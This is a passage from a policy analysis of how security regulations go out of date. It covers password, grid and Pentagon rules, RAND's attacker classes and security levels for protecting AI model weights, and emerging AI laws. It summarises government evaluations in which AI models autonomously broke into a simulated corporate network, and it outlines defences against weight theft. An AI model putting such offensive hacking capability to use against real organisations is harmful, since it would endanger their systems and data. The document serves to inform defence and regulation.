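The chemical arrangement fits model weights better at the top tier, where regulators would have few plans to judge and attackers could read any published list and work around it. But the top tier would also need some fixed controls that no plan could replace with alternatives, which Congress did not allow in CFATS. At the lower tiers, a list would be cheaper for everyone if someone kept it current. NERC has a mixed record of doing so, since it was slow to revise its standards for virtual machines, the software that lets one physical computer act as several.

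## How security rules go out of date and how they are renewed

A security rule usually records what its writers considered good practice at the time. Companies buy equipment to match, and auditors turn the text into checklists. If researchers later find that the practice does little good, a company that drops it still breaks the rule until the regulator changes the text. This problem is worst for prescriptive rules because they name the practice itself. NIST took more than 30 years to reverse its advice on changing passwords, and power companies will have waited about 12 years for grid standards that fit virtual machines.

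### Scheduled password changes

*Password Usage* (1985), a standard for federal agencies from NIST (then the National Bureau of Standards), set a maximum lifetime of one year for any password and suggested one month for systems that needed the most protection. Short lifetimes were sensible because changing a stolen password locks out the thief, and because an attacker has less time to guess each password.

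People who are made to change a password tend to alter the old one. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested how easily the new passwords could be guessed, using old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts at a university that had required a change every three months. Given an earlier password, their program could guess a later one within five tries for 17 percent of accounts. An attacker with a stolen password file, who can guess without being locked out, could work out 41 percent of the later passwords in about three seconds each.

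In 2017, NIST reversed its advice on periodic password changes. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* said that systems "should not" require them but must force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. The 2025 edition changed "should not" to "shall not".

Some other rules still require regular password changes where a password is the only check on a user's login. The grid standards require a change at least every 15 months. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle card numbers, kept its 90-day limit when it was rewritten in 2022, though a business can now monitor the accounts automatically instead. The older reasoning still has some force for these accounts, because a stolen password does most harm where there is no second check. But a company that follows NIST's current advice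 exactly could fail an audit under these rules.

### The Pentagon and revision 2

Pentagon contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information must follow NIST's Special Publication 800-171, the 110-item standard that Dempsey compared with TSA's directive. The contract clause used to require the version in effect when the Pentagon invited bids, so each new revision would have applied to new contracts automatically. On 2 May 2024, 12 days before NIST published revision 3, the Pentagon suspended that requirement and specified revision 2, which dates from 2020.

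The reason for the suspension was that the Pentagon was about to launch a programme in which outside assessors certify contractors, and it had based the scoring on revision 2. In the new version, NIST had reorganised the 110 requirements into 97 and left agencies to fill in many details, such as how often a contractor must review its accounts. Without the suspension, contractors would have had to comply with a version that no assessor was ready to check.

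The certification regulation of October 2024 also named revision 2, so the Pentagon needs another rulemaking to adopt a newer revision. When certification requirements began to appear in contracts in November 2025, revision 2 had been out of date for 18 months.

This did less damage than the password rule, because many of revision 2's requirements carried over and contractors may go beyond them. Contractors can still pass without some of what NIST added, such as a plan for managing supplier risks. A careful company can fill such gaps itself, but it doesn't have that option when an outdated rule requires it to do the wrong thing.

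### Grid standards and virtual machines

The grid standards assumed that a computer was a physical object in a known place. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) describes the approach as device-based and centred on traditional security perimeters. For example, a power company had to record the software on each device. Such records suit virtual machines poorly, because a virtual machine can move between servers, and two that need different levels of protection can share a server.

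Virtual machines were already common when FERC approved version 5 of the standards in 2013, and NIST had published a guide to securing them in 2011. In 2016 NERC, which writes the standards, assigned a drafting team to address virtualization. NERC sent FERC the revisions on 10 July 2024, and FERC approved 11 revised standards on 19 March 2026 in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026).

Companies then get two years to prepare. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the start date as 1 April 2028, although counting 24 months from the order's effective date of 26 May 2026 would give 1 July. Companies can opt in to the new standards earlier, at set dates.

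FERC took only 20 months of those 12 years. NERC spent eight years drafting, partly because the power industry votes on its standards. Voting helps to avoid unworkable detail like that which TSA ordered in 2021.

The old standards probably delayed the use of virtual machines, which are a useful defence. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents power companies, told FERC that virtual machines improve security by isolating systems from each other and reduce dependence on particular hardware. The institute has an interest in flexible rules, but the benefit is real. NERC also rewrote some requirements as security objectives so that they would adapt better to future changes.

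### Expiry and outside standards

An expiry date forces a regulator to review its rule. TSA has to renew its pipeline directive about once a year, and it used the first renewal to drop the patch deadlines. But operators can't be sure what they will have to do after the current version expires. If nobody acts in time, the rule lapses, as the chemical-plant programme did in 2023. An agency can also meet the deadline by reissuing the old text with a new date.

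Regulators can also cite a standard maintained by an outside body. A US federal regulation that formally incorporates a publication covers only the approved edition, not later revisions. Companies therefore know exactly what the law requires, and the public has had a chance to comment on it. But the regulation starts to go out of date as soon as that body begins work on the next edition.

Lawmakers can avoid this by citing a standard's future versions too. Nevada requires businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the "current version" of PCI DSS, by the deadlines in the standard. The state does not have to update its law when the standard changes, but it has handed part of its lawmaking to a private council founded by card companies. If the council weakened the standard, Nevada's legal requirement would weaken with it. The Pentagon's old clause worked similarly, and the Pentagon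 suspended it the first time a major revision was about to take effect.

TSA's 2021 patch rule relied on the federal catalogue of exploited flaws, which CISA keeps updating, but fixed the deadline for patching at 15 days. The catalogue has stayed more current than the deadline. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that in December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to patch "within hours, not days". Few pipeline controllers could be patched that quickly, but 15 days is now far too long for an office system exposed to the internet.

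### Alternatives to the written control

A regulator can leave a rule's text unchanged and accept substitutes for what it requires. FERC set up such a system for the power grid in 2008, mainly so that companies would not have to scrap old equipment that still worked. If one of six listed reasons prevents a company from meeting a requirement, it can apply for a "technical feasibility exception". The company has to justify the request, describe its other protections and plan how it will eventually do without the exception.

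NERC wanted to replace this with the phrase "per system capability". A company would decide for itself that a device could not perform the required action, choose an equally effective measure and show the evidence at its next audit. NERC argued that applications for exceptions had fallen significantly and that the change would reduce paperwork. It also wanted to add the phrase to six requirements that had never allowed exceptions.

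FERC approved the wording but objected that nobody would oversee the exceptions if companies could grant them to themselves without reporting them. It ordered NERC to write criteria for the exceptions, make companies report when they use one, and send FERC a yearly summary without company names. It did not require companies to get approval in advance.

That seems a reasonable compromise. Reviewing every request in advance had overstretched TSA, while NERC's first proposal would have avoided this work but lost the information. Reports can also help identify outdated requirements, because if dozens of companies claim the same exception, the requirement is probably out of date.

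PCI DSS 4.0, published in March 2022, goes further with its **customized approach**. The council states an objective for most requirements, and a company can meet the objective with a control of its own design, without proving that the standard control is impossible. The objective of the 90-day password change is to stop someone from using a stolen password indefinitely when nobody has noticed the theft. A company might instead check passwords against lists of leaked ones and block logins from unfamiliar devices.

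The company must document the control, analyse the risk and test whether the control works. An outside assessor then devises separate tests and decides whether the control meets the objective. This costs more than working through a checklist, and two assessors may disagree. Businesses that assess themselves, as many small shops do, cannot use the approach. The council also excluded some requirements from it, such as the ban on keeping a card's security code after the payment has gone through.

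Healey suggests a similar privilege for companies with strong security teams and cites Basel II, an international banking agreement that let sophisticated banks measure their operational risk with their own methods. The Basel Committee dropped that option in its 2017 reforms, partly because banks' results were too hard to compare, so the precedent is less encouraging than he implies. A regulator of AI developers would likewise need a way to tell whether one developer's unusual defences were as good as another's.

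### A fixed duty with changeable guidance

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The safety regulator fills in the details through approved codes of practice, which it can revise after consultation and with a minister's consent. Ignoring a code is not itself an offence, but if prosecutors charge an employer with breaching the duty and show that it ignored the relevant code, the employer must prove that it complied in some other way. The Act has lasted more than 50 years because most of the details that go out of date are kept outside it, in documents such as these codes.

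Decker found that regulators often pair goals with non-binding guidance or a "safe harbour", a method the regulator promises to accept. Some regulators told him that companies had found new ways to comply, which helped accepted best practice keep up with technology. Smaller firms sometimes did too much or too little to meet the goals, and consultants emerged to tell them what the goals meant.

In the United States, guidance has less force, because an agency generally cannot punish a company just for ignoring it. Guidance also stays current only if the regulator revises it. DHS could have revised its detailed 2009 advice for chemical plants without a new regulation, yet that advice apparently remained the main guidance until the programme lapsed 14 years later.

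The methods differ greatly in speed:

| Method | Example | Time to change |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly reissue | TSA's pipeline directive | About 12 months |
| Ordinary rulemaking | TSA's permanent rule | Begun in 2022, unfinished in June 2026 |
| Mandatory standard written with industry | Grid standards for virtual machines | 12 years from drafting team to start date |
| Citing an outside standard's current version | Nevada and PCI DSS 4.0 | Two years from publication until the old version lapsed |
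| Customized approach | PCI DSS 4.0 | As soon as the company can design, test and defend a control |
| Changeable guidance | DHS's chemical guidance | Months in principle, 14 years without a replacement in practice |

### How fast attackers' tools improve

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models, has estimated how quickly these models are getting better at hacking. It gives them self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then works out the length of task a model can complete 80 percent of the time.

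AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI made that estimate in February 2026, three months after it had estimated eight months. Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. These are the results for a rule that the regulator reissues every year and for one that takes four years to write:

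| Doubling time | Growth over 12 months | Growth over 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 months | 7.6 times | 3,340 times |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 1,190 times |
| 5.0 months | 5.3 times | 780 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 64 times |

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from the US developer Anthropic, could manage tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If task length keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the best models would handle tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and of about eight working weeks after four years. If it doubles every eight months, the four-year figure is 17 hours. The two estimates of the doubling time were made three months apart, but their forecasts differ by a factor of nearly 20 over four years, the time it takes to write a regulation.

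The four-year column is simple arithmetic, not a forecast. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. AISI fitted the trend to a small number of models, and it wrote that the evidence does not show how the pace will change, when AI will reach any particular level, or how these skills would work against defended systems. It also limits how much text a model can process per task to keep results comparable, and it later found that raising such limits changes how fast the most capable models appear to improve.

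Thefts do not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. A model that can work alone for eight weeks would help a spy who needs to find a software flaw much more than a spy who plans to bribe an engineer. Defenders can also use the same models to find flaws in their own software before spies do.

The estimate could also be too low. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released after AISI's February estimate, did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI later spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would get through. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got through in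 all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI developer more than a pipeline does. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, Help Net Security reported. But AISI had switched off the model's safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords, and nobody was defending the network. A misconfigured router also gave the model a better starting position than AISI had intended. The NCSC cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

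The NCSC told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely out of date. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had already warned in June that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). A one-year rule issued in January 2026 and based on the previous year's analysis would still have been in force when the NCSC gave this advice.

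Attackers may soon have these skills. The NCSC expects models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's to become available during 2027 as open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### What lasts, and what goes stale unnoticed

Many specific rules are still useful. In December, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, recommended a second login check, protected administrator accounts and tested backups. He acknowledged that none of his advice was new, writing that the "tools, standards and frameworks" that can protect the country already exist and only the urgency has changed (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). A second login check would probably have kept Colonial's attackers out in 2021.

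Prescriptive rules can stay useful even when attackers move fast, because time limits and particular technologies tend to go out of date first, while the basic job of a control often stays the same. A rule requiring a second proof of identity would have lasted the past decade, but not if it had specified a code sent by text message, because thieves learned to intercept the codes and NIST restricted their use in 2017. The broader wording, however, lets a company comply with the weakest method on the market. The NCSC now prefers passkeys, which are login keys that a fake website cannot capture.

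Regulators can also write a rule that goes beyond current practice. Healey cites the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required a 90 percent cut in car emissions before the technology existed. Manufacturers had catalytic converters by 1975. This approach works best where someone can measure the result, so regulators could more easily require a new kind of secure hardware for storing weights than a 90 percent cut in the risk of theft.

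Flexible rules go out of date too, and if the plans are secret, outsiders cannot see it happening. Pipeline operators must ask TSA to amend an approved plan when they permanently change their own measures, but that requirement does not apply when attackers' abilities change. An operator could therefore keep following a plan based on the attackers of 2023. The yearly assessments would catch a broken firewall, but might miss an attack that nobody had thought to test.

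The chemical programme had a similar weakness. Owners in the top two tiers answered its questionnaire again about every two years. In that time, the length of AISI's hacking tasks would grow about 34 times if it kept doubling every 4.7 months. The questionnaire dealt mainly with the chemicals on site, so an owner whose stock had not changed would have had little reason to rethink its computer security.

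Continuous checking solves part of this problem. According to Healey, FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, has begun to replace periodic compliance reports with continuous validation that controls are working. But a control can work as designed and still be useless against a new kind of attack. A regulator would therefore also need to reopen approved plans when the threat changes, for example when a model first gets through a test like Zero Energy, rather than wait for the next scheduled review.

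## Security levels for weights, defined by the attacker

To reopen security plans when the threat changes, a regulator must first have described the threat. The chemical-plant and power-grid rules instead grade sites by the harm an attack would cause. For model weights, RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five classes, estimated what each class could do, and defined a security level to match each one. Some company policies and laws now use these levels.

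### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes **operational capacity** categories and numbers them OC1 to OC5. They describe operations rather than organisations, so a capable criminal group counts as OC2 when it sends out untargeted attacks and as OC3 when it spends months on one company.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
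| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Opportunistic hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Standard operations by many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

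These figures are rough upper limits, and the budget covers only the operation itself. Ten million dollars for 100 people over a year is $100,000 each, which would leave little after wages. But a state has usually paid for its tools already and can reuse them. In its 2026 report on algorithmic insights, RAND notes that a software flaw unknown to the vendor sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million and stays out of public view for 6.9 years on average. An OC2 attacker could spend the whole budget on the cheapest one, while a state may keep a stock of them.

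OC4 and OC5 attackers also have powers that criminals can't easily buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the leading countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A hundred such operations would take up to 10,000 people and $1 billion. This is plausible for the largest states, since the FBI's director implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Such a state could aim one operation at an AI developer without giving up much.

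An insider, such as a disgruntled researcher, also counts as OC3, although one employee has far less money and hacking skill than a criminal syndicate. RAND grouped the two because they cost about as much to defend against, even though only some of the defences overlap. The second security level therefore does not cover insiders, whom RAND names as one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. A law that required only that level would not make companies guard against an employee who copies the weights before resigning.

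### What each class can do

RAND listed 38 routes that an attacker could use to get closer to a model's weights:

| Category | Routes |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 |
| Misusing existing login credentials | 4 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 |
| Physical access to systems | 7 |
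| Supply chain | 3 |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery | 5 |

Only 15 of the 38 fall into the first four categories, which cover ordinary hacking. A developer with excellent software security could still lose its weights to a bribed employee or a compromised supplier.

To estimate who could use each route, RAND consulted 32 experts, including 14 from leading AI companies and six from national security jobs in government. The researchers scored each route for each class of attacker from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility), giving 190 scores in all. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, so each score is a rough centre of opinion, not a strict average.

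A score describes how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it would take several more steps to copy them. The scores therefore show which routes a developer has to worry about for each class of attacker, but not how likely the developer is to lose its weights.

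Eight routes scored 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. RAND first assigned the defence against each route to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1. For example, if a route scored 1 for the three weakest classes and 3 for OC4, the defence against it would go in the fourth level. The researchers then revised the lists of defences with the experts, partly to add backups.

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about states and about physical, human and supply-chain routes of attack. The estimates may also be too low, because analysts can only study detected attacks. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public.

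### What the levels claim

RAND then defined a security level for each class. An SL1 system likely stops amateurs, and an SL2 system likely stops most opportunistic professionals. The exact wording matters more for the three higher levels:

| Level | A system that... | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | "can likely thwart" | OC3: "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart most" | OC4: "standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" |
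| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" | OC5: "top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions" |

RAND's claims get weaker as the attackers get stronger. It says that an SL3 system will likely stop its attackers and that an SL4 system will likely stop most of them. For SL5, it says only that someone could plausibly claim the system does the same. If a law copied the SL5 wording, a developer could argue that a plausible claim was enough to comply.

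A developer could also meet SL4 and still lose its weights. Suppose its defences stop nine in ten OC4 operations, which counts as "most", and it faces five in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Unlike the rule for child-resistant caps, SL4 has no pass mark, because RAND put no number on "likely" or "most".

Like the design basis threat for nuclear plants, the levels define which attackers a developer has to keep out. But they include no measure of whether the developer has succeeded, so they are closer to principles than to performance standards, and an inspector would need something more concrete to check.

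### Benchmark systems

For each level, RAND also described a **benchmark system**, a list of controls that it estimates to be the minimum for reaching the level. So the framework has two parts. The level states a result, as a performance-based rule would, and the benchmark names controls, as a prescriptive rule would. Each benchmark includes everything in the ones below it. These are some of the controls that SL3 and SL4 add:

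| Subject | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage of the weights | Central storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| Use of the weights | Only through software that makes copying harder | Specialised hardware for every external connection |
| People | A programme to detect insider threats | Occasional integrity tests for staff, and vetting of investors |
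| Testing | An elite outside red team that can see the design and code | Automated and manual attempts to steal the weights |
| Existing standards | NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent | FedRAMP High, the strictest US baseline for government cloud services |
| Independent layers of security | Two | Four |

The SL5 benchmark asks for eight independent layers and for protection equal to what the US government requires for its most sensitive secrets.

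An inspector could easily check some of these controls, such as whether the weights are on dedicated devices. Others, such as SL4's "significant investment in advanced security systems", need judgement. Even counting the layers is difficult, because two layers that rely on the same login system are not really independent.

Some of the controls would repeat problems from earlier rules. SL4 includes strict application allowlisting, which TSA ordered for pipelines in 2021 and dropped a year later. Allowlisting should work much better on a small set of servers that hold weights than on hundreds of pipeline controllers. SL3 relies on the NIST standard that the Pentagon froze at revision 2, so a law that copied the benchmark would have to specify the revision.

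RAND called its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and wrote that they should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. It expected to correct them over time. Irregular, the company of RAND report co-author Dan Lahav, describes them as "preliminary".

One reason for this caution is that attackers need only one open route. RAND notes that extra spending on defenses against hackers doesn't make up for weak protection against thieves in the building, and that a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine can make all the other protections useless. A company with 95 percent of the controls may therefore still be easy to steal from, because the missing controls may include the one needed to stop the attack.

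RAND suggests a more modest use. If a company consistently falls short of a benchmark, it probably hasn't reached the level. If it lacks a few items, it may have reached it another way. An inspector could use the list this way and ask the company to explain each gap, but would then have to judge the explanations, as TSA did with alternative measures.

RAND's interviews suggest that a regulator would find it difficult to shorten the list to a few mandatory controls, because the experts agreed more about what to include than about which measures matter most. Many of them, however, agreed strongly on two priorities. One was sound basic infrastructure, which lets a security team see and control what happens on its systems. The other was confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it but was not ready for production use in 2024.

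The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought that the SL3 benchmark would stop every attacker, including the strongest states, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a number of people in the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. A regulator could therefore require SL1 and SL2 controls with broad expert support and SL3 controls with some argument over details, but its list of SL4 controls would depend partly on which experts it agreed with.

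### Turning SL5 into requirements

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft, and it lists security staff from several leading AI companies among its contributors. The standard is meant to let a developer switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

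Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls. Many of the controls leave details for each organisation to decide, and the overlay makes them prescriptive by specifying those details, without rewriting the catalogue. For example, NIST tells organisations to install vestibules with interlocking doors, which stop one person from following another inside, at locations they choose. The draft requires these vestibules at every entrance and exit of the protected area. NIST also lets organisations decide who may enter without an escort. The draft allows only people who have passed the highest of five vetting grades, and two of them must be present at all times.

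The first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare:

| Area | Example | Why it takes years |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Windowless, shielded rooms based on the US standard for handling intelligence secrets | A company can't add them to an existing data centre at short notice |
| Hardware | AI chips that block the rest of the computer from reading the weights | Chipmakers have to design the protection in before production |
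| Workforce | Five grades of vetting, with repeat checks every 13 to 18 months | A company has to build the vetting system and put its staff through it |

RAND had advised companies to finish one level before investing in the next, but to start early on anything that takes a long time if they had only a few years. The draft follows that exception. A developer that met the whole draft would still not be at SL5, because most controls from existing high-security baselines also apply and later versions will add them.

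Some of the requirements cannot be met with products now on sale. Thiergart and colleagues found that current AI chips fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on a separate processor for part of their protection, and chipmakers' own threat models leave out physical attacks. Vetting has limits too. A company can ask staff to fill in a form modelled on the US government's clearance questionnaire, but it can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough against a foreign intelligence service.

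### A limit an inspector could measure

One requirement in the draft is close to a performance standard. Weights are very large files, so Thiergart and colleagues want hardware that limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Stealing the weights over the network would then take at least the file size divided by the speed limit.

If the weights take up two terabytes and a regulator wants a theft to take at least a year, outgoing data would have to be limited to about 63 kilobytes a second. The model could then send roughly ten 1,000-word answers a second, at about six kilobytes each. That might be enough for a small research team, but a public chatbot with millions of users would need far more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by sending only the finished answer and keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside.

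An inspector can measure the speed of a connection and do this division, whoever designed the system. The result would hold even if the attacker used an unknown flaw, provided the hardware limit worked. But the draft sets no number and lists the threshold among its open questions. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and a thief who could compress the file would need less time.

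Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed strongly about this kind of limit. Some called it incredibly useful and said it need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to that work. They may have had different uses in mind, because a limit that suits internal research would severely restrict a public service.

The draft avoids this conflict by leaving out public services. Thiergart and colleagues expect the main user of SL5 to be a developer whose models do much of its AI research, so they cut the protected network off from the outside world completely. A developer could not sell online access to a model that exists only on such a network. They also cover sabotage and protect the developer's research, while RAND's levels cover only the theft or copying of weights. A law that referred to "SL5" would therefore need to specify which version it meant.

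### Levels for know-how

A thief might want a developer's methods as well as its weights. RAND's report on algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI models better or cheaper to build, keeps the five classes of attacker and adds five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. It lists 44 attack routes, including six specific to insights, such as steering a researcher into revealing something in conversation.

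The insight levels add to the weight levels, partly because a stolen model can reveal some of the techniques used to make it. A developer doesn't have to choose the same level for both. It could secure its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2 if it thought attackers were more likely to target the weights.

Limiting the rate of outgoing data does not prevent the theft of secrets through conversation, so the main defence is to ensure that few people know everything. At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive research only with those who need it. ISL3 makes these divisions formal, and ISL4 enforces them with encryption. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive areas, and the benchmark includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. RAND acknowledges that separating research areas this way would be particularly hard in AI, because researchers often need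 to combine ideas from several areas.

RAND calls this framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It estimates what it would probably take to protect a particular technique against a particular class of attacker, if a company wants that protection or others expect it. The researchers did not say which techniques deserve protection. The 2024 levels likewise don't specify which models need SL3 and which need SL4. A legislator has to decide this, because a duty has to apply to particular models.

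The second report also shows that the choice of experts affects a benchmark. Its 20 participants included people from traditional cybersecurity, some of whom doubted that soundproofed and shielded rooms were worth the cost. Participants from the intelligence world mostly thought such rooms essential against state attackers. A regulator that consulted only one group could end up with a noticeably different list.

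### Whether anyone can verify SL5

Testing SL5 directly would require an OC5 attack, which would take 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. No regulator is going to commission one. Ruling out a success rate above one in 20 would take 59 failed attacks in a row, which at RAND's maximum budgets would cost $59 million for SL3 and $590 million for SL4. A single failed OC4 attack would cost $10 million and still be consistent with a true success rate as high as 95 percent.

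SL3 is therefore the highest level that a regulator could test using people who resemble the real attacker. Ten experienced testers can work for several months, and they can imitate an insider by starting with an employee's account. At SL4, testers would lack a state's stock of tools and its power to intercept communications, though RAND asks for a red team with experience of intelligence agencies.

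Much smaller tests can still show that a developer falls short of a security level, though no affordable test can confirm that it meets SL5. For example, if ten testers with $1 million steal a dummy file, the developer has not reached SL3, let alone SL5.

Under the draft standard, the company's chief security officer or site security manager would check the controls and accredit the rooms, whereas the US government accredits the rooms where its agencies handle intelligence secrets. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether the company's accreditation gives meaningful assurance compared with the government's. The Pentagon's experience of letting contractors certify themselves suggests that it doesn't.

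The objection is right when inspectors have to certify that SL5 has been achieved. It is weaker when designers use SL5 as a target, because it can help them decide that ordinary network encryption isn't enough or that a building needs shielding. But if inspectors can check only the controls, the benchmark becomes the actual legal requirement at the top level, a use RAND warned against.

### Attackers with better tools

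RAND defined its classes by people, time and money, and did not specify what software the attackers have. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra break-in to the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network took 15 hours and cost $168, well within the limits of OC1, the class for amateurs. Although that test lacked defenders and safeguards, $1,000 clearly buys more hacking than it did in 2024.

RAND's definitions allow two ways to classify an amateur with such a tool. If the class depends on money and time, the amateur stays in OC1, OC1 becomes more dangerous, and a developer would have to add controls to remain at SL1. If it depends on ability, the amateur moves up to OC2 or OC3. The controls for each level could stay the same, but far more people could carry out an attack that SL2 was not meant to stop. Under either reading, a developer that changed nothing would be less safe than before and might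 still describe itself as SL2.

OC5 partly avoids this problem because RAND defined it by skills "years ahead" of public knowledge, so the definition keeps up with improvements in public tools. The controls in the SL5 benchmark don't change with it, so the benchmark still becomes outdated.

The change is also uneven, because AI models help mainly with the 15 ordinary hacking routes. RAND placed attackers on a single scale, where each class can do everything the class below it can. A small criminal group with a very capable model might match OC4 at finding software flaws but have no legal cover and nobody inside the company, so none of the five classes describes it well.

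It would therefore be better to update the scores for each route than to argue about which class an attacker belongs to. RAND says its scores show current feasibility, which may change substantially. If OC3's score on one of the eight state-level routes rose from 1 to 2, the rule for placing defences would move the matching control from the SL4 benchmark to SL3. Repeating the 190 expert ratings every year would take very little work compared with writing a regulation. The first set dates from 2024, before most of the growth that the AI Security Institute has measured in the length of hacking tasks AI can complete.

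Developers usually have the best models before anyone else, which helps their defence. The SL4 benchmark already includes a security team that can find unknown flaws in the software it uses, and AI makes finding them much cheaper. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, but defenders have to fix the flaws they find, and some systems, such as the chips that run the models, take years to replace.

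The NRC changes the design basis threat for nuclear plants by deliberate decision, but RAND's attacker classes change whenever someone releases a better AI model. A regulator could make these changes explicit by stating which tools each class has, such as the best AI model that anyone can download. A new release would then clearly make that attacker stronger, and developers would know why they had to improve their security.

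## What AI laws and company policies now require for weights

The European Union has come closest to writing RAND's approach into law, because developers who follow its official code must say which attackers they are defending against. California requires large developers to publish a security plan and follow it, and New York and Illinois will soon do the same. AI companies have also written their own standards, some of which cite RAND's levels. None of these requirements sets a security result that an inspector could measure.

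| Duty | Kind of rule | Attackers to plan for | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Management-based, with default controls | Non-state outsiders, insiders and any others the developer expects | Only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate |
| California's SB 53 | Management-based | Insiders and outsiders of no stated ability | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Management-based | As in California | Not required |
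| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2028 | Management-based | Much as in California | Every year |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary management-based promise | None | Promised, without a common method |

### The European Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to give them adequate cybersecurity. This rule is principles-based. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers a more detailed way to comply.

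A signatory first sets a "Security Goal", which "specifies the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against". The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. It must also take account of what the company's models can do now and will probably be able to do later.

Two signatories can therefore defend against different attackers. A company that expects a foreign intelligence service to target it has to defend against that service, but the company itself decides whether it expects to be targeted. Given how many operations RAND thinks the leading states can run each year, a frontier developer would struggle to argue that none of those states will target it.

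The Code then lists controls in a format much like the card industry's customized approach, with an objective and a default way of meeting it. These are some of the entries:

| Objective | Default control |
|---|---|
| Account for every copy of the weights | A secure register of all the devices and places that hold them |
| Prevent access to stored weights | Encryption of at least 256 bits, with the keys in a dedicated security chip |
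| Prevent unnecessary access | Approval for each person and program, checked at least every six months |
| Keep out people who seek a job in order to steal | Background checks on staff who have access or could get it |
| Find gaps in the defences | Frequent red-teaming "as appropriate" |

An inspector could easily check the first three. The register also addresses one of RAND's main concerns, copies of the weights forgotten on less secure machines.

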